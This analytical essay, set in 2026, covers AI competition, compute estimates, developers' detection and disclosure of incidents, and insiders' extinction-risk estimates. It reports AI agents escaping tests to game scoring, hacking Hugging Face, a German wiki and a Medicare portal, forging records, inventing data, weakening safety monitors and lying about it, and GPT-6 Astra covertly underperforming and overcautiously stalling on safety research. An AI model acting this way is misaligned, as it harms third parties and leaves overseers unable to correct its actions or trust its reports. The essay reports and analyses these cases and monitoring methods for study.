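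In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, released Composer 2, a model it said performed about as well as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. It told customers only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Until then, a competitor could easily have credited the whole model to Anysphere.

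Airbnb uses a model from Alibaba in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. Both companies told investigators that they chose these models for their performance, price and flexibility. Uren reports that DoorDash treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks the files it downloads. The House report argues that American businesses and officials have overlooked security risks, but Uren calls its account of those risks "a bit handwavy".

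American developers may have misjudged the market more than their customers did. The House report found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Developers could have underestimated demand for such models, or understood it but preferred the higher profits from closed ones. Their public statements don't show which is true. Opinion about the Chinese models can also change quickly. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX also has a commercial reason to phase them out, since it develops its own Grok models.

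### Estimates of Claude's computing power

Insiders knew better than outsiders how much computation Anthropic uses to train its models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically been too high. He reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

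One outside estimate shows how such errors arise. In the discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the analyst Vladimir Nesov explains an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for models in the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov estimates the size of the model from Anthropic's prices, an assumed profit margin and an assumed chip speed, then assumes that training uses a certain amount of text for each parameter (one of the model's learned numbers). Nesov revised several of these assumptions after Kaplan's disclosure.

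| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use at one time | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens of training text per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Operations implied by six per parameter per token | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The computation grows with the square of the model's size, because a larger model needs more operations for each token and more tokens. Making the model about 30% smaller therefore halves the computation, and halving the text per parameter halves it again. The estimated number of chips fell only by half because Nesov also now assumes that Anthropic used a more precise number format, in which each operation takes longer. Comparing only the operations would have exaggerated the error in Nesov's hardware estimate.

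Kaplan's statement covers "most" of the year's models, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for each. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, so outside estimates for them may still be about right. Anthropic also benefits if investors consider it efficient, though the disclosure could bring it more regulation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that the company has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

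McCandlish supports this expectation by saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, though it can't see their training data. The company may be right, and its prices and published results give it some evidence. But its rivals could believe the same about themselves, because each developer knows all of its own recent improvements and few of anyone else's.

### Beliefs about a race

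Estimates of a rival's position matter most when companies or governments use them to decide how fast to go. Amodei has argued that the United States can slow its AI development only by as much as its lead over China allows. On that view, someone who thinks the lead is two months and someone who thinks it is a year will disagree about how much the country can slow down, even if they agree about the danger.

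In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans fear losing to China more than the evidence justifies. Chinese models have been months behind on general tests throughout the past year, but Qian finds that many people in Washington are still reacting to the "DeepSeek shock" of January 2025. They cite Chinese advantages that are weak evidence of who has the best models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and Chinese developers are short of advanced chips rather than power.

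The loss of researchers to China looks smaller in the data than in the news. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian's case is strong if the race is to build the most capable model, but weaker if it is to win customers, since the House report documents real Chinese success there. Public tests also compare only released models, and American companies hold some models back, so the true gap could be wider than the tests show.

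The "missile gap" of about 1960 is a well-documented case of a country overestimating its rival. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts lowered their estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

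Secrecy and incentives both contributed to the mistake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production, and American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but did not want to reveal the flights behind his doubts. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and its intelligence staff gave much higher estimates than the Army's and Navy's. Officials with access to secret evidence still disagreed, because the evidence was incomplete enough for their interests to influence their conclusions.

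The Kennedy administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it had learned in its first year that the Soviet force was small. The supposed missile gap was not its only reason, but the case supports Qian's worry that a belief about a race can influence decisions after the evidence for it is gone.

Governments also underestimate rivals. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. An AI company that considers only the missile gap, when American officials overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, might dismiss a new competitor like DeepSeek. AI developers have one advantage over the intelligence analysts, because they can test a competitor's model as soon as it goes on sale, whereas American officials waited years for good photographs of Soviet missile sites.

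### Secrecy and competition law

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to share information they had long kept from each other. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a measure of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan responded 12 days later with Anthropic's equivalent figures. Both men want developers to agree on signs that AI is advancing too fast for people to monitor it safely.

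Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's data let outsiders see for the first time that this loss was falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Tests of what the models can do did not show a similar acceleration, and researchers disagree about why.

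These figures still can't show which company is ahead. OpenAI measures its models on a sample of its own code, and Anthropic uses different data, so a lower loss at one company may only mean that its text is easier to predict. Later stages of training also greatly affect a model's abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149.

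Companies that share too much also risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. A company can study a rival's public products and prices, but if the two privately exchange costs or release plans, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of an illegal agreement. This protects customers, who benefit when companies don't know how little they could get away with offering, but it also makes it harder for developers to correct a false belief that a rival is about to overtake them.

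Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. If a court accepts that argument, even open statements about slowing down could be risky. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

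Legal experts mostly oppose such an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust*, and most of the experts preferred guidance from regulators. Pachocki's proposal avoids a private deal, because each company would publish its own data and commit separately to stop at a common limit until it can monitor its models well enough. But each company would still need a way to know whether the others had kept their commitments.

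More information might not make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build a powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to neglect safety, while a team that doesn't know may be more careful. The model assumes that the teams can't make binding agreements. Shared information might reduce the danger if companies could use it to verify that everyone had slowed down.

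## Do developers notice harm and dangerous behaviour from their own systems?

A company can record what its own models do, though it can't watch its rivals' unreleased ones. Much of the public evidence on how well this monitoring works comes from OpenAI, whose agents repeatedly broke rules during training or testing in 2026. OpenAI's staff found and published several cases that outsiders would probably never have discovered. In other cases, people outside the company noticed first, or OpenAI knew for weeks before it told anyone.

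### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 AI agents broke into its systems and gained access to internal data and login credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and stopped it. It reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that AI agents had run it from start to finish, but it didn't know whose they were.

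OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents had left the test environment to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 10–13 July. Staff found the agents' activity on 19 July, after an alert about OpenAI's own network, and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

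Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, but OpenAI took about ten days to learn that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could see the damage but not its source, while OpenAI had the agents' records but had not recognised what they showed. Hugging Face's public notice probably helped OpenAI's staff make the connection.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In mid-May its agents began leaving one another messages on an internal system, although the company had set them to work separately. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team saw some of these messages and found that the agents had internet access they weren't meant to have. On 4 July the agents' activity made the system fail. The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the failure did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

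Ajeya Cotra and another METR staff member, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later checked part of the story, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. The reason agents most often wrote down was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

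METR took no payment, and it says that, apart from the removals identified in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the agreed scope was narrow, and the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion or the quality of the company's inquiry. OpenAI supplied the data, nearly all of it from a single week. The investigators established what the agents did and why, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, still comes from the company.

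The agents also interfered with the evidence. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators studied, an agent deliberately produced a false record of an action. All the examples they found were obvious tests, and they saw no agent alter the master copies. The investigators would have been less likely to find a subtle forgery.

### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

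In May 2026, AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a low-traffic German site for programmers, and by June its only moderator was deleting their pages. Two AI safety researchers recognised the activity in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agents, according to *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* in Outlook Business. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI. Anyone can choose a username, but server records also pointed to a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

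The researchers published their findings on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the posts had stopped, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports close to 18,000 posts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disputed that the agents hacked the site and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

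In the Australian case, by contrast, the victim did not notice the breach at all. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

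OpenAI found the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks later. By then, 12 weeks had passed since the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company emailed a public mailbox and said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

Some checking before reporting was reasonable, because a company that reported every suspicion at once would alarm many people needlessly. For example, officials also looked into three other Australian websites that the agents may have visited, and concluded that those visits were normal. But a provisional warning would have let the portal's managers secure it sooner and judge the urgency for themselves.

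This breach is evidence for both sides. The Australian government might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not searched its own records. But OpenAI began that search only after the Hugging Face break-in, and otherwise the breach might have gone undiscovered.

### Misbehaviour that leaves no outside witness

On 16 September OpenAI began publishing individual cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the first six. In one case, a model looking up earnings figures used somebody else's access key without permission, failed to get the figures and invented them. In another, models left working notes with instructions for later stages of the same job to hide mistakes from the user. An outsider would have little chance of noticing either case.

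OpenAI took days or weeks, and possibly months, to notice misbehaviour by its own models. It discovered the access key case of 15 May ten days later. Another model put unrelated instructions into its own notes on 18 July, and OpenAI found out after 22 days, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. A third model uploaded a file to the internet to cite it as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the date of discovery, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same case to October 2025. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months.

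OpenAI sometimes acts on what its staff notice. The company reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access to a model built for long tasks because limited use by staff had revealed failures that its pre-release tests had missed. It then wrote new tests based on those failures. In the autumn it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because internal testing had found more deception than in earlier models (Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*).

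Engadget reports that on 3 and 6 October, agents doing routine coding work for OpenAI staff weakened the monitoring that the company uses to catch misbehaviour. One of them then falsely denied doing so. A company that uses such agents to maintain its own software can't assume its monitoring still works.

Under the new scheme, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a little investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of them.

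### A model that did worse safety research

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model by November 2026, posed a harder problem because it often did poor work. On safety research, it added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. According to the company's November report, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, in most of the sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

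OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra's abnormal behaviour because their work was going slowly. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*). This researcher could compare two models on the same project, whereas the programmers in METR's 2025 trial could only imagine how long their work would have taken without AI.

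OpenAI then tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but different names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the others. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

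A search for open admissions would have missed most of the problem. The gap shrank from six percentage points to five when OpenAI excluded runs in which Astra refused, and it was still 4.7 points when OpenAI also excluded runs in which the model's reasoning contained a stated intention to withhold help. In employees' everyday use, the reasoning contained such a statement in 0.25% of requests for safety research and 0.11% of requests for capabilities work. OpenAI treats the 0.25% figure as a possible lower bound. If everyday work resembles the test, that figure covers only a small part of the underperformance.

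The gap nearly disappeared only when OpenAI left out every run in which Astra expressed any ethical doubt. The most likely explanation is therefore excessive caution, especially because some of the work involved training models to evade monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of a plan to obstruct safety research, but it can't rule out motives the model didn't write down.

Researchers first noticed the problem on 20 August, and OpenAI published its report 11 weeks later. In September one user, keltan, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had complained that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into work for the institute but not into work for a youth arts charity. An outsider with access to Astra could have run a paired test like OpenAI's, but would not have seen Astra's reasoning or the records of OpenAI's staff.

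| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When OpenAI recognised it | When OpenAI told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an access key | 15 May | OpenAI | 25 May | 16 September |
| German wiki | May to 22 June | The site's moderator | Some weeks before 4 September | 5 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |
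| Instructions in a model's notes | 18 July | OpenAI | 9 August | 16 September |
| Poor work on safety research | Not dated | OpenAI's researchers | 20 August | 4 November |
| Weakened monitoring | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | By 20 October | 20 October |

OpenAI disclosed the October cases within 17 days, after taking 16 weeks from discovery to publish the earlier access key case. The new scheme may have helped. OpenAI still did not report quickly on Astra, but that case needed experiments. The fastest disclosure was about Hugging Face, where the victim had already gone public.

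### Harm that never reaches the developer

In all these cases the agents were working for OpenAI itself, in training, tests or staff use. Harm to customers is harder to find. OpenAI describes one method on its alignment blog, in which AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, then check whether the chatbot's behaviour might explain it. The search covers only users whose settings allow it, and it would probably miss someone who thanked the chatbot for wrong medical advice and came to harm a month later.

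Some people harmed by an AI system never use it. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter in the style of a bank, the request looks ordinary in the developer's usage logs. The person who loses money may tell the bank or the police, but none of them is likely to know which company's model wrote the letter.

A developer can even record a harm as a success. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the providers probably logged the requests as prevented misuse.

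A developer cannot see what happens at its rivals either. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also reported misbehaviour by their models months later, according to The Indian Express, and the industry has no common standard for disclosure. METR, an outside organisation, has documented dozens more cases across the major companies and wants developers to log them systematically, The Decoder reports. Incident databases and reporting laws may fill some of the gaps.

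### Why incident counts are not rates

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models, according to *Fortune*. This count does not measure how dangerous the models are, and OpenAI warns that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The count depends on how many tasks the models perform, how often they misbehave, what share of the misbehaviour OpenAI detects and what share of that it publishes. Outsiders usually know none of these quantities.

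In the invented example below, a company publishes every harmful act that it detects.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million | 8 million |
| Rate of harmful acts | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 2,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Harmful acts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share detected | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Published incidents | 50 | 800 | 400 |

In the second year, each task is half as likely to cause harm, but there are four times as many tasks, so the public suffers twice as many harmful acts. Detection also becomes eight times better, so published incidents rise sixteenfold, and a newspaper might wrongly report that AI had become far more dangerous. In the third year, the monitors lose most of their ability to detect harm, perhaps because models have become better at hiding what they do. Published incidents then halve while harmful acts quadruple.

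Counts by date can mislead too. *Fortune* notes that most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. Misbehaviour may have peaked then, but some later cases may not have been found yet. If ten cases happened every month, and a company found half of them within a month and the rest over the following three months, a chart would always show about ten cases in the older months and five or fewer in the latest one. The danger would always seem to have just fallen.

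Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to publish, and OpenAI's long list may partly reflect how hard it has searched since July. After the Hugging Face break-in, it adjusted its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour the investigation had uncovered, reran them on old records, and found that such behaviour had been increasing during training. The earlier monitoring had not led the company to stop it.

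OpenAI does publish some rates of misbehaviour. Mediafax reports that monitors found notes telling a model to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and in 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. Because these figures are shares of the summaries checked, the eightfold fall is much better evidence of improvement than a shorter list of cases would be. But they cover one kind of misbehaviour in two training runs, whose tasks may have differed.

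The rate of warnings depends on how well the monitors detect misbehaviour as well as on how often the model misbehaves. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many serious warnings as Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also altered its visible reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of tests, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitors may have seen less of what it did. Warnings can also be false, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers that a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions.

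One way to estimate what a monitor misses is to have two groups search the same records independently. Suppose a company finds 40 cases, outside investigators find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The outsiders caught 12 of the company's 40, or 30%. If they also caught 30% of all cases, there were about 100 in total, and the two groups together found 58 of them. The method assumes that every case is equally easy to find. Both groups would miss well-hidden cases, so the true total would probably be higher.

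## What weight do insiders' estimates of catastrophic risk deserve?

Several people who build AI have publicly put the chance that it will kill everyone at 10% or more. Their warnings are good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but the percentages deserve much less weight. Most of these estimates come from people who chose to speak out, and nobody can check their accuracy yet. Insiders probably know more than others about how soon models will gain dangerous abilities, but they have no comparable advantage in judging whether a catastrophe would follow.

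### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Two current Anthropic employees then publicly supported some of his claims, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The other, Samuel Marks, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

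If Marks is right about seniority, senior staff may worry more because they know more. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, so many early employees who are now senior were probably worried about AI before they saw any of the company's private results.

The nonprofit Palisade Research has published filmed interviews on frominside.ai with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that figure absurdly high.

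Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed to take part were mainly people with views they wanted to share. Safety teams were overrepresented. When SMARTmania wrote about the series, Palisade had filmed 22 interviews but released only 12, and only one of those 12 people had worked at Anthropic. Palisade admits that the group is not representative, and it broadly agrees with Coxon.

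The interviews show that some people with inside experience hold these views, and why some of them stay. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. The interviews can't show how common such views are. Palisade could find 12 worried people in a workforce of 5,000 whether half the staff were worried or only 50 people were.

A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier developers that appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026). By September it had about 1,400, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety (Fortune, 2026).

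The statement asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, it does not call for a stop or a pause. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as a precaution, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

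The list of signatories shows that support for having a way to slow down extends beyond safety teams and beyond any one company. It doesn't show what share of staff agree, because it doesn't include the number of people who could have signed. The 1,400 signatories would be 14% of 10,000 eligible people, but less than 3% of 50,000. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never read the statement.

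### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Surveys of AI researchers in general cover more people, selected more carefully, although few of them work at frontier developers. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to Portfolio. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large figures, and 26% put the chance at 25% or more.

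The median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but opinion shifted less than this doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can double when only a few people change their minds. Across the survey's three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had given 5% instead of 10% or more, the median would have stayed below 10%.

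The versions differ slightly. One asks about future AI advances in general, another about people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third about the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the control version and 5% for the other two. These answers are inconsistent, because any catastrophe that results from losing control of AI also counts under the general version. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so the groups answering them were similar and the wording probably caused the difference.

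The question also covers outcomes other than human extinction. Katja Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of their probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it is low. Headlines that report the result as the chance of extinction therefore overstate what respondents said.

A University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, gives a very different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) were all more common.

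The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the UCL team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement. Closely related answers went into separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. But malicious use could just as fairly be combined with misuse, overuse and uncritical use, for a total of nearly 25%.

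Even 12% is far below the 51% of AI Impacts' respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Most of this gap probably exists because the UCL survey asked people to choose one worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is already causing harm.

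AI Impacts' results support this explanation. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various developments deserve over the next 30 years. Some 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. UCL's respondents also put disinformation first when they chose harms from a list, so the two groups look much more alike when they answer similar questions.

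### Who answers, and in what format

Only a small minority of the people invited to either survey responded. AI Impacts had a 10% response rate in 2024. The UCL team reports 7.6% for its survey, while AI Impacts puts the UCL rate at 4%, because they count responses differently. Of the 99,516 people UCL invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. For its own survey, AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison, and the gap between the surveys is smaller than the AI Impacts FAQ suggests. AI Impacts did more to persuade people to answer, including paying them, whereas UCL offered nothing.

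The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions framed the subject around existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that its invitation does not mention risk, and that half of respondents answer questions about everyday harms before any mention of extinction. It also roughly estimates, from a tiny informal poll, that about a tenth of the people who don't answer refuse because of their opinions.

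The effect of such refusals would be small. Suppose that a tenth of the 90% who didn't answer in 2024 refused for this reason and would have put the risk at zero, and that the other nonrespondents had the same views as the respondents. Then the share of all researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would be about 46% instead of 51%, and the mean would be about 17% instead of 18%. The median would drop below 10%, but the finding that many researchers see a serious risk would stand.

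Surveying an audience that already cares about the subject has a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that asked nearly the same question as AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap mainly to differences between the groups, including who chose to attend, and to changes in the question, its format and the date. Palisade's interviewees also volunteered, and may differ from their colleagues as much as this audience differed from AI researchers.

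The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 experiment, people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts says it knows of only one time researchers have found this effect, and that someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the survey's median, but it doesn't show which format is more accurate.

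Definitions of catastrophe also vary widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that questioned 272 experts in three rounds, a procedure known as the Delphi method. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI harm a chance above 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Nvidia's market value fell by almost six times that amount in one day in January 2025, though the experts probably had other kinds of loss in mind.

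If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Many of the risks share causes, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure, but one that still makes such a catastrophe quite likely. Unlike most forecasts of extinction, these estimates can be checked against events in a few years.

| Who answered | What the figure describes | Figure |
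|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind | Human extinction | At least 10% |
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as above | Median about 50% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | A million deaths or a $100 billion loss by 2030, for each of 18 risks | More than 10% |
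| 3,718 AI researchers, mid-2024 | Share whose main worry is existential risk | 3.4% |

The 10% figure appears in several rows but means something different in each. Hubinger's forecast is much stronger than the typical researcher's in the AI Impacts survey, because he excludes outcomes that people survive and sets a ten-year limit.

### Does distance lend enchantment?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", because the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. Their evidence for this is weak. The survey shows that researchers have many different worries, but the results don't include a measure of how certain they were, and people can disagree widely while each is sure of their own opinion.

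The survey's comparisons with the British public give mixed support to the idea that people far from a technology judge it more decisively. 36% of the public said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. But when asked whether companies should be free to train AI on public text and images, 25% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers.

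Differences within the profession are more relevant. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). This suggests that working close to products makes people doubt grand claims. But "companies" here includes every kind of firm, so the result is weak evidence about frontier developers. The frontier staff who have spoken publicly work closest to the most capable models, and they include some of the people who make the most dramatic forecasts. Self-selection could explain this, so it doesn't refute the UCL team's claim either.

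Some evidence suggests that people who know more about the arguments worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who were least concerned about catastrophe were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

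The experts may worry because they understand these ideas, or they may have learned the ideas because they were already worried. Similarly, people who know the most astrological terms are probably also the most likely to believe in astrology. A more informative test would be to teach the ideas to a random half of a group of sceptical researchers and see whether their estimates rise more than the other half's.

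### What forecasting records add

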